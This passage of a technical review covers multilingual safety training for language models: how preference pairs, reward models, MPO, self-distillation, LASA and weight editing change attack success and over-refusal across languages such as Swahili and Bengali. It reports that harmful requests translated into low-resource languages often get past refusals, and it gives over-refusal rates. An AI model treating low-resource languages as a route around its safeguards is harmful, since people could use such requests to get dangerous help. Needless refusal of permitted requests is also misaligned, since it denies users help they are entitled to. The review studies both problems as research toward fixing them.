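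These rates are very low, and I would not expect them to carry over to Igbo. (The "low-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.)

These languages have far more text than Igbo or Swahili. The test is close to the training data because the same generators produced both. The two classifiers that filtered the pairs also judged the answers, with GPT-4o-mini settling disagreements. Restoring refusal to a model that once had it may be easier than teaching it from scratch.

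### Mixing local and global harms

Native speakers wrote too few Aya prompts to train on, so Aakanksha and colleagues had Command R+ generate more by rephrasing 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages. Command R+ and a larger Aya 23 model answered the new prompts, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety pairs, which they mixed with 30,000 general ones, so safety pairs made up about 15% of the data. The chosen answer in a safety pair is not guaranteed to be safe, because GPT-4 only judged it better than the other answer.

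They trained Aya 23 8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO on the pairs, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. GPT-4 and native speakers then judged how many answers to a sample of Aya prompts were harmful.

| Training | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| Supervised | 11.2% | 25.6% |
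| Supervised, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4's verdicts were too lenient, but they ranked the four models in the same order as the speakers' verdicts. Adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning made the model slightly less safe and somewhat more useful, raising its win rate over the original model on general instructions from 67.4% to 71%. DPO alone had a win rate of 48%. The speakers judged at least a quarter of the answers harmful after every kind of training. GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the model could learn little about harms that GPT-4 fails to detect.

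After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased.

The researchers also trained models on only one kind of harm. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the model trained on local harms did best on both kinds:

| Safety data | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
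|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

It is surprising that training on local examples reduced global harms more than training on global examples did. Perhaps a model that learns to recognize a veiled insult in Hindi can easily recognize an open threat. The model may also have become more cautious in general, which counting harmful answers can't show. Native speakers only checked models trained on both kinds of harm, so this comparison relies on GPT-4's judgments alone. With supervised fine-tuning only, the advantage of local examples on global prompts was much smaller (11.0% against 12.7%).

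### Choosing which pairs to keep

A developer with plenty of machine-made answers can try to keep only the reliable ones. CM-Align uses the model's own English as the standard:

1. Ask the model each question 30 times in English and 30 times in every other training language.
2. Pick the English answer that agrees best with the other English answers.
3. In each other language, mark the answer closest to that English answer as chosen and the one furthest from it as rejected.
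4. Drop the question if the answers don't differ, then train with DPO plus an imitation term.

Agreement is measured by the final number for mathematics, a combination of two similarity scores for code, and the similarity of the answers' embeddings for general instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained three models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, and tested them in those languages and others, including Bengali and German.

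| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8% → 65.1% | 29.4% → 47.4% | 33.6% → 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0% → 60.7% | 46.5% → 59.0% | 26.2% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9% → 61.2% | 38.9% → 53.3% | 44.1% → 55.3% |

The training included no Swahili, so the Swahili mathematics scores help separate the effects of bad data from those of weak language ability. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 51.2% to 61.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B from 3.2% to 8.0%. Better pairs in other languages helped the model that could already do mathematics in Swahili but did little for the one that couldn't.

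CM-Align does not test safety, where its standard, the most typical English answer, would be less reliable. In mathematics, a majority vote among Llama-3.2-3B's English answers was right 90.8% of the time. But if a model usually complies with a harmful request in English, the method would mark compliance as the better answer in every language. It would also spread biases in the English answers to other languages. Thirty English answers to the question about Badjao schooling could all repeat the same politely worded prejudice, and a Filipino answer that rejected the premise would then look like the outlier.

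The choice of measure also matters. When the researchers used embeddings to compare mathematics answers, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell to 57.8%, below its starting score. Embeddings would probably distinguish a flat refusal from a set of instructions, but they might barely distinguish a refusal that reveals one dangerous detail from one that doesn't.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, filter pairs by their effect on other languages. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores them itself, and the best and worst become a pair. After an unfiltered first round of DPO, the filter works like this:

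1. Keep a running average of each language's gradient during training.
2. Where two languages' gradients have a negative dot product, remove the part of each that opposes the other: g ← g − (g · G′ / ‖G′‖²) G′, where G′ is the other language's average.
3. Add up the adjusted gradients to get a consensus direction.
4. Compute the gradient of every new pair, and keep the half in each language that points most nearly in the consensus direction.

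A toy example with two parameters shows which pairs this method keeps. Suppose the average gradient is (3, 1) for English and (−1, 2) for Korean. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Removing the opposing parts gives (2.8, 1.4) and (−0.7, 2.1), which add up to a consensus gradient of (2.1, 3.5). A Korean pair with gradient (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with this consensus. Another with gradient (−2, 1) has a similarity of −0.08, so the filter would probably discard it, even though it is closer to the Korean average than the first pair is (cosine similarity 0.80 against 0.60). The filter can therefore discard pairs that are more typical of a language than the ones it keeps.

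Li and colleagues trained on 100 prompts in each of ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the originals on general instructions. In its best round, Llama-3-8B won 73.2% of comparisons with the filter and 66.5% without it. Gemma-2-2B won 69.2% with the filter and 59.5% without it. A much simpler filter, which kept the pairs with the largest difference between the model's own two scores, reached 70.6% for Llama and 67.7% for Gemma. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from removing doubtful pairs, and less from resolving conflicts between languages.

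Nobody has tested this filter on safety data either, and it could remove valid pairs as well as mislabeled ones. Reversing a label reverses the direction of the pair's gradient, so the filter should catch many reversed labels if most labels are right. But one of the pairs it ranked lowest was a Chinese example whose label favored a family dinner with dumplings over a Western banquet, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is valid data. The filter might also rank low a pair that reflects a Korean preference for indirect refusals, or one whose label depends on knowing a local slur.

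### Harmless requests and unpaired labels

RefusEU's chosen answers are all refusals, so nothing in the pairs teaches a model to answer a harmless question. The obvious remedy is to include harmless requests, but these often come with just one good answer and no rejected one. KTO can use such data because it learns from single answers. With h, as before, for how much more likely an answer has become, and equal weights for good and bad answers,

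loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β(h − z))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β(z − h))

where z is an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted from its frozen copy. A good answer lowers the loss by becoming more likely than that general drift would suggest, and a bad one by becoming less likely.

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) built Singlish preference data for SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages. They placed posts from a Singaporean web forum and Reddit in prompt templates. For unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote the preferred refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, and the original model's answers served as the rejected ones. Safe prompts had only the model's ordinary answer.

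| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last row shows that the harmless examples prevented over-refusal. Without them, KTO refused even more safe prompts than DPO did. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit from DPO by pairing each ordinary answer to a safe prompt with a needless refusal. Such refusals are easy to generate, so KTO's advantage here may be mainly convenience.

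The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the table shows a fall from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the 99% figure in their review. Even the remaining 8.7% is doubtful. If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, nearly all the answers flagged as toxic must also have counted as refusals. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word, or the refusal detector may have counted answers as refusals when they began with an apology and then complied. Having people label a few hundred answers would settle the question.

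### Replacing only the harmful words

Neuwinger and colleagues built harmless requests from the same sentences as harmful ones so that the two would closely resemble each other. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, supplied the test prompts described earlier. It also includes training prompts in 44 languages, built from 2,000 harmful English prompts.

Gemma-4-31B first replaces the few words that make a prompt harmful with labelled slots. The burglary question, for instance, could become a template about getting into a [building] while a [person] is away. GPT-OSS-120B checks that the template makes sense on its own. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, then translates everything except the slot labels. Because the template contains nothing harmful, Gemma should be much less likely to refuse to translate it. If the judge finds a mistake in a translation, Gemma edits only the faulty words, for up to three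 rounds.

Gemma then fills the slots in the target language. Harmful terms recreate the original intent, with up to five versions of each template and paraphrase. Benign terms turn the burglary template into, for example, a question from someone locked out of their own flat while a flatmate is on holiday. For local versions, Gemma uses a "cultural card" that lists a language community's groups, institutions and historical events. Gemma wrote the cards, and another model, Gemini Flash 3.6, checked them. The judge examines each finished prompt and separates benign requests that a model can answer fully from those where a good answer should withhold something. Only the first kind is used to measure over-refusal.

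In early versions, the judge sometimes explained correctly that a prompt was harmful and then returned the opposite verdict. This error accounted for most of the rejected prompts. The researchers now ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion and combine the answers in code. They also dropped an AI grammar check after an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged were false positives.

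Slots also limit the kinds of harm the data can contain. The pipeline drops prompts whose harm doesn't come from a few replaceable words, so it would miss a request that is harmful because of its tone or premise.

Labels still come from the English seeds, so one wrong label can spread to up to 660 prompts (15 harmful versions in each of 44 languages) unless the judge rejects them. A local name can also make a request more serious than the original. The safety experts mentioned earlier endorsed only 65% of the benign labels, and several said that a prompt labelled benign could be harmful in a particular context, as the question about the locked flat might be. If the training prompts have the same problem, about a third of the benign examples teach a model to answer requests that an expert would treat with caution.

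### What training on the templates achieved

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on refusals, answers to benign prompts and general instructions. They then had each fine-tuned model write answers, built preference pairs from those answers and applied DPO. Each cell below shows the rate before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. OR-Bench is an over-refusal test that other researchers built.

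| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, HarmBench pairs | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
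| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced attack success for every model except the newer Apertus, which had little room to improve. It also raised over-refusal on the matched benign prompts for the other three, most for Olmo. DPO then lowered over-refusal on those prompts for all four models and kept attack success low. Because the preference pairs came from the model's own answers, they contained the mistakes it was making, including needless refusals.

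On OR-Bench, however, DPO raised over-refusal for Apertus-8B and nearly doubled it for Olmo, while Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of that may be justified, since the researchers' judge considered about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts harmful. The safety gains also look smaller on outside data. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual toxicity test, the rate ended lower for Olmo and the newer Apertus but higher for Llama (4.4% to 6.1%) and Apertus-8B (4.7% to 5.8%).

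The loss in mathematics ranged from about 7 points for Olmo to 15.5 for Llama, and DPO recovered almost none of it. The researchers suspect that the poor quality of the general instructions they mixed in caused the loss. Training on those instructions without the safety data would test this.

Attack success fell nearly as much in languages missing from the training data. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something shared across languages, such as more accurate detection of requests to refuse. Errors in any one language's data may then matter less than they would if the model learned to refuse separately in each language.

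All the HarmBench figures depend on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which belongs to the same family as the model that checked the training data. Two judge models from another family reassessed 5,000 answers and agreed on the direction of the main results. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model family, but they could still reflect a leniency that AI judges share. The experts in this study rated the prompts. Having native speakers label a few hundred of the trained models' answers in each language would test the safety claim more directly.

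## Transferring safety from the best-aligned language

A developer can take the training signal from the language in which the model is already safest, usually English, instead of collecting labels in every language. An English reward model can score answers in other languages, or the model can learn to treat a harmful request in Swahili the way it treats the same request in English. This avoids some of the errors in translated data, but it works only if the model's English behaviour is right and the English version of a request is equally harmful.

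### Scoring other languages with an English reward model

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested summarisation in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and conversation in three. They used the reward models either to guide reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several sampled answers. The second method leaves the language model unchanged.

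Reward models borrowed from another language generally worked. In the best case, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original fine-tuned model more than 70% of the time. The alternative is to translate the preference data and train a reward model in the target language. Across all 30 pairings of different languages in the summarisation task, borrowed reward models averaged a 58.8% win rate, compared with 57.5% for those trained on translated data. The difference is small, but borrowing also requires less training, since one reward model can serve every language.

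Sometimes a reward model trained on another language beat one trained on human judgements in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because reward models learn to overrate particular words. A Spanish policy can exploit the words that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it rarely writes the words that an English one overrates. Their direct evidence is thin, because a simple model given only which words a text contained explained 65% of the variation in scores when the text was in the reward model's own language and 63% when it wasn't.

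Losing those word-level habits could be a disadvantage in safety training. Refusals rely on stock phrases, and a reward model that recognises "I can't help with that" might not recognise the Turkish equivalent. Neither task in this study tested safety.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, did include safety. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into four languages and used each version to train separate reward models from two small multilingual models. They then tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench. The table shows how many points more accurate the English reward model was than the target-language one, with Llama-3.2-3B before the slash and Qwen2.5-3B after it.

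| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

The English reward model led on safety in every comparison, by at most 4.5 points. It did badly on ordinary Chinese chat, where the Llama version ranked only 54.7% of pairs correctly. Its largest lead, on Chinese reasoning, was over a reward model that scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Many of the reasoning questions involve code or mathematics, so the translator may have ruined the reasoning training pairs.

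The target-language reward models learned from machine translations, while the English model learned from the undamaged originals, so these results don't show that English labels are better than native ones. Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training on English disturbs the base model's internal representations least. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the practical advice is the same for a developer whose only alternative is translated data.

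They also used the reward models to build DPO data. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Since every comparison was within one language, a constant shift in that language's scores would not have changed the picks. Training on the English reward model's picks raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 11.8 points, and the result was never more than 1.5 points below that of training on the target-language reward model's picks. The prompts were general instructions. None of the languages in either study has as little text as Igbo, for which Shen and colleagues' reward model was no better than chance.

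### The gap that MPO copies

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) needs no separate reward model. Zhao and colleagues score each answer by the average log-probability that the language model gives its tokens:

score(y) = (1 / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by length removes the advantage that short refusals have under CPO. For example, if a refusal has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.20, and a harmful answer has 200 tokens averaging −1.25, their totals are −24 and −250, but the length-normalised reward gap is only 0.05.

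The researchers measured this gap on 100 translated pairs and compared it with how often each model failed to refuse the prompts.

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | Attack success | 9% | 22% | 15% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma-2 | Gap | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
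| | Attack success | 0% | 9% | 4% | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | Gap | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | Attack success | 13% | 9% | 20% | 21% | 69% | 98% |

Llama-3.1's gap of 1.58 in English means that a typical token of the refusal is nearly five times as likely as a typical token of the harmful answer. In Swahili, it is only about 5% more likely. Within each model, languages with larger gaps were safer, with only a few adjacent languages in the ranking out of order. The gap is less useful for comparing models, since Qwen2.5 in English and Gemma-2 in Korean had almost the same attack success rate despite gaps of 1.87 and 0.44.

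DPO's implicit reward was unreliable, giving Llama-3.1 a larger gap in Bengali than in English. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the missing length correction and the reference model, among other things. They had to use the base model as the reference because developers hadn't released the versions from just before preference training.

### One update, worked through

MPO trains the model to make the gap in each target language match the English gap for the same pair:

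loss = (β · gap_target − gap_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

A frozen copy of the model provides the English gap, so the target stays fixed during training. The second term keeps the model stable in English, where h is the model's internal representation at the last token of the English prompt and h_ref is the frozen copy's.

Take the Swahili pair above, with a gap of 0.05, and suppose that its English version has a gap of 1.58. With β = 1, the first term is (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. Its slope with respect to the Swahili gap is 2 × (0.05 − 1.58) = −3.06, so widening the gap lowers the loss. As a simplification, treat the two average log-probabilities as numbers that training can adjust directly, with a step size of 0.1:

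| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, average log-probability | −1.20 | −0.894 |
| Harmful answer, average log-probability | −1.25 | −1.556 |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 0.662 |
| First term of the loss | 2.34 | 0.84 |

The next step would be smaller, and the loss stops widening the Swahili gap when it reaches 1.58. Because the loss is squared, it shrinks a gap that overshoots the target, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' description of the model as keeping or enlarging such a gap. With β = 1.5, which they used for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the gap stops growing at two thirds of the English gap.

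The loss resembles IPO, which also gives each pair a finite target, but IPO's target depends on the label, whereas MPO takes both the size and the direction of its target from the English model. If someone mistakenly marks the harmful answer as better and the translators copy that label, both gaps change sign, but the loss stays the same because it squares their difference. Reversed labels copied from English therefore have no effect on MPO. Correct labels have no effect either, so if the model ranks the harmful answer higher in English, MPO trains it to do the same in Swahili.

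MPO doesn't remove translation errors. It needs a translated prompt and two translated answers in each target language, and Zhao and colleagues used the same 700 pairs for it as for the standard methods. If a mistranslation makes the Swahili prompt harmless, MPO trains the model to refuse it as firmly as the harmful English original. If translation garbles the refusal, MPO raises its probability as DPO would, but only until the gap reaches its target.

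### Results and ablations

MPO reduced Llama-3.1's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.91% to a reported 5.98%, although the six language rates in the paper average 5.50%. The best standard method, ORPO, reached 11.48%. Gemma-2's rate fell from 10.95% to 6.77%, but Qwen2.5's fell only from 37.62% to 30.32%, and its Swahili rate was still 92.38%. Scores on general knowledge and conversation hardly changed for any of the three models.

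MPO's results on poor translations are more impressive. On Llama-3.1's own translations, it reached an average of 5.61%, compared with 34.45% for DPO plus imitation. MPO was also the best method with all three versions of the NLLB translator. These results fit the idea that a fixed target limits the damage from bad text, although removing the imitation term may also have helped.

The researchers then replaced the English gap with another language's gap or with a constant for every pair. The rows are ordered by average target size, using each language's gap before training.

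| Source of the target gap | Average target | MultiJail average |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.20% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.50% |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.91% |
| Constant | 0.5 | 21.17% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.99% |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.20% |
| English (MPO) | 1.58 | 5.98% |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.13% |
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.12% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that English provides a better signal than the other languages, and that a target for each pair is better than one constant. The table supports a simpler explanation, that most of the effect comes from the size of the target. Arabic did about as well as a constant of similar size, and the constant 1.58 did slightly better than English on safety. On the conversation test, it scored 5.17, only slightly below MPO's 5.25. The paper describes the constant's gains as limited, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

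Using English is still a convenient way to choose the size of the gap. A constant of 2.0 was safer but lowered the conversation score to 4.47, and a developer wouldn't know in advance how large the constant could be before the score dropped. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of reference language matters beyond its average gap. Qwen2.5 has similar average gaps in Chinese and English, yet its attack success rate was 30.32% with Chinese as the reference and 35.61% with English. That comparison also changed which language the second term protected, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference language.

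Removing length normalisation raised Llama-3.1's average to 45.13%, worse than no training. Replacing the term that protects English representations with a KL penalty gave 42.06%. Removing that term altogether made the model slightly safer (4.87%) but lowered its conversation score to 4.86, with a large drop in Japanese. The worst change was calculating the English gap from the model in training instead of from the frozen copy, which raised the average to 65% and the English rate to 57%. Both sides of the comparison can then move, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the English gap.

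### Is the gap comparable across languages?

Tokenisers split text in less familiar languages into more tokens, and MPO divides by the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss how this affects the comparison.

Suppose an English refusal has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −24, and the harmful answer has 200 tokens and a total of −556. The per-token averages are −1.20 and −2.78, a gap of 1.58. Suppose the Bengali versions have the same totals but twice as many tokens. The averages become −0.60 and −1.39, and the gap falls to 0.79, although each whole answer is just as likely as its English version. MPO would then push the Bengali totals much further apart than the English ones to reach 1.58.

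Tokenisation can't explain most of the measured difference. The Swahili text would need about 32 times as many tokens to shrink a gap from 1.58 to 0.05 this way. But tokenisation could matter for smaller differences, and it could make MPO's target too demanding for some languages. Dividing each translation's total by the token count of its English original would be a simple check.

The gap may also depend on who wrote the refusals. Only the English refusals in the training data are in Llama-3.1's own words, and a model usually assigns higher probability to its own wording than to someone else's. The average English gap in the training set is also 1.58, which suggests that the researchers measured the gaps on these same pairs. If so, part of the difference between English and Swahili comes from authorship. Having the model write its Swahili refusals directly would remove that part, if it can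 write them.

### Doing without translated answers

Several methods from 2026 need translated prompts but no answers in the target language. Since answers are longer than prompts and easier to damage in translation, this should remove much of the noise.

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language. The loss pushes the model's internal vectors for the same prompt in different languages to point along the same line. If training changes how the model responds to the English vector, its responses in the other languages should change too. Bu and colleagues report better safety across several models and training methods, with limited effect on general ability.

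This idea is in some tension with the findings of Hong and colleagues, whose reward models generalised worse when training had made the representations of different languages too similar. Merging languages may be safe for recognising harm but not for everything else. A developer who used the consistency loss would want to check that the model could still tell languages apart where the difference matters, for instance when a phrase is friendly in one and insulting in another.

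*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes MSD, a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student receives only a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Either the teacher (off-policy) or the student (on-policy) can generate the training answers, so nobody has to write or translate them.

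The loss gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is sure and the student disagrees:

weight = (1 − H / log 32) · (1 − p_student)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's distribution over its 32 most likely tokens, and p_student is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's most likely token. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student assigns a probability of 0.2 to the first word of a refusal, the weight is 0.72. If that probability is already 0.95, the weight is only 0.045.

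Training used prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The on-policy version cut Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.21% to 2.03%, and its rate in Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, from 69.52% to 4.13%. Llama-3's Swahili comprehension must therefore have been much better than its original safety record suggested. Neither weak pretraining nor bad Swahili training pairs can have been the main obstacle to safety in Swahili for this model, at least on requests like these.

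Qwen3-8B is a different case. With the off-policy version, its Swahili rate fell only from 94.92% to 63.81%, and most of the remaining rate came from invalid answers (57.14 points) rather than unsafe ones (6.67 points). The model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a usable reply in Swahili. More accurate preference labels probably wouldn't fix this.

Giving the teacher ready-made refusals worked much worse than giving it the English prompt and the instruction to reason. With the refusals, Llama-3's attack success rate was 11.55%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.17% to 18.58%. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut to the refusal instead of a reason for it. They put the cost of generating answers with GPT-4o at $1,200 for preference methods and zero for MSD. MSD still needs accurate translations of the prompts and a model that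 is already safe in the teacher's language.

### Finding the harm inside the model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for a layer where the model organises prompts by meaning instead of by language. They ran the same requests through the model in several languages and measured how tightly the internal vectors at each layer clustered by request and by language. They call the layer with the largest difference between the two the semantic bottleneck, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At this layer, a question about building a bomb sits close to its Swahili translation and away from other Swahili questions.

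A small classifier then learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the vectors at that layer. The last stage trains the model to answer, with the classifier's score as an extra input and a loss similar to KTO. Yang and colleagues trained on prompts and answers in English, Chinese and Korean only.

LASA reduced Llama-3.1's attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.0% to 1.7% on average and from 46% to 8% in Swahili. KTO alone left the Swahili rate at 19%. The difference was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, where LASA reached 13% in Swahili and every standard method stayed at 44% or above. Placing the classifier at the final layer worked worse than ordinary KTO, which supports the claim that its location matters.

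The classifier was also more accurate in Swahili for models with more general knowledge in Swahili, though the gains shrank as that knowledge increased. The reported curve fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but it has three adjustable constants and describes only one family of models. Still, the direction makes sense, because the classifier can't find a harmful meaning that the model hasn't extracted from the text.

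Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, change the model's weights in a single calculation, without any training. They first find "safety neurons", units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying the English ones made the model safer in other languages too, but unevenly, and low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English. So they calculate an edit ΔW that moves the neurons' response to a harmful low-resource prompt towards the English response, by minimising

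‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

Each X holds the neurons' inputs from one kind of prompt, and D is the change needed to match English. The second term penalises changes to harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The researchers also limit the edit's rank, so that a few example prompts can't determine too many weights.

Suppose each matrix is a single number, with a harmful input of 1, a harmless input of 0.5, a required change of 2, γ = 4 and λ = 0. The best edit is then 1, which makes only half of the required change. If the harmless input were zero, the best edit would be 2, which makes the full change. The method therefore achieves the least where the model represents harmful and harmless prompts similarly, as it might in a language it reads poorly. In tests covering eight languages, Liang and colleagues report much lower attack success in low-resource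 languages and little loss of reasoning ability.

### How far the results can be compared

MPO, MSD and LASA all have results on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Safety training data | Model | Average | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Prompts and two answers in 7 languages, including Swahili | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% → 6.0% (6 languages) | 37.8% → 10.8% |
| MSD, on-policy | Prompts in 4 languages, without Swahili | Llama-3-8B | 21.2% → 2.0% (10 languages) | 69.5% → 4.1% |
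| LASA | Prompts and answers in 3 languages, without Swahili | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% → 1.7% (10 languages) | 46% → 8% |

The averages are less comparable than they look, partly because the ten-language versions include Italian, Vietnamese and Thai, in which the models were already fairly safe. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B also had an attack success rate in Swahili of 98% in Zhao and colleagues' test but 56% in Yang and colleagues', although both describe the same judging procedure. LASA's percentages are nearly all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 prompts per language instead of the full 315. A difference of three or four points in its results could easily be chance.

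The retests of MPO in both newer papers are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained it in their three languages and got an average of 5.3% for Llama-3.1, which was worse than KTO's 3.4% and about the same as ORPO's 5.1%. In the MSD experiments on Llama-3-8B, MPO scored 11.84% and rDPO did better at 6.09%. But rDPO cut the model's multilingual knowledge score from 48.17% to 22.86%, while MPO left it at 47.87%. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Even so, MPO's large lead over the standard losses seems to depend on the set-up, and there is better evidence that it does little damage to the model's other abilities.

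The general tests in these papers again provide little evidence about over-refusal, which a model could transfer from English to every other language.

### What English can't pass on

The main objection to all these methods is that they copy the dominant language's mistakes and can't teach the model about a harm it doesn't recognise in that language. In Zhao and colleagues' own ablation, using Bengali to supply the target gap raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate in English from 14.6% to 35.6%, because English inherited Bengali's weak preference for refusing. Any blind spot in English will spread to other languages in the same way.

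English isn't always the best source language. MPO worked better on Qwen2.5 with Chinese as the reference, though MSD worked slightly better on Qwen3 with English. The Llama-3.3-70B model that Neuwinger and colleagues tested complied with harmful English prompts more often than with translated ones. A developer should measure which language is safest before choosing one as the teacher.

Harms that depend on local knowledge are harder to deal with. Suppose a model gives the polite but prejudiced answer to the English version of the question about Badjao schooling. MPO would take its target from that preference, and MSD's teacher would probably reach the same answer. The Persian question about a "little monkey" is even harder because translating it into English makes it sound affectionate, which removes the harm before the transfer begins.

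Zhao and colleagues reply that safety guidelines are universal principles that all users must follow, and they cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. On this view, transferring English safety behaviour to Swahili imposes nothing new on Swahili speakers. Zhao and colleagues leave differences in cultural values to future work.

The reply is reasonable for requests such as the burglary question. Few people would want a model to refuse it in English and answer it in Swahili, and a company with one policy ought to enforce it in every language. But a company's terms of use don't show what people in different countries accept. A universal rule also doesn't supply the local facts needed to apply it, as with the Hausa answer about toxic products. In discussing reward models, Wu and colleagues similarly concede that people may judge culture-specific text differently from one language to another.

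The objection has limits. The dominant language is the one in which most of the training took place, and English text may well contain more about the Badjao than Filipino text does. If the model has learned from English text that schools have excluded them, transfer could improve its Filipino answer. MSD's teacher also receives the original request alongside the English one, so it could recognize the Persian insult if the model had learned the phrase anywhere in training. The harms that transfer can't address are those the model has never learned about or doesn't connect with the request.

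LASA's results on emoji suggest that these connections are a weak point. Its attack success rate was 3% when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, but 11% when the reader had to work out the meaning in several steps. ORPO's rate in the second case was 4%. A remark that is offensive only to someone who knows its history may pose a similar problem.

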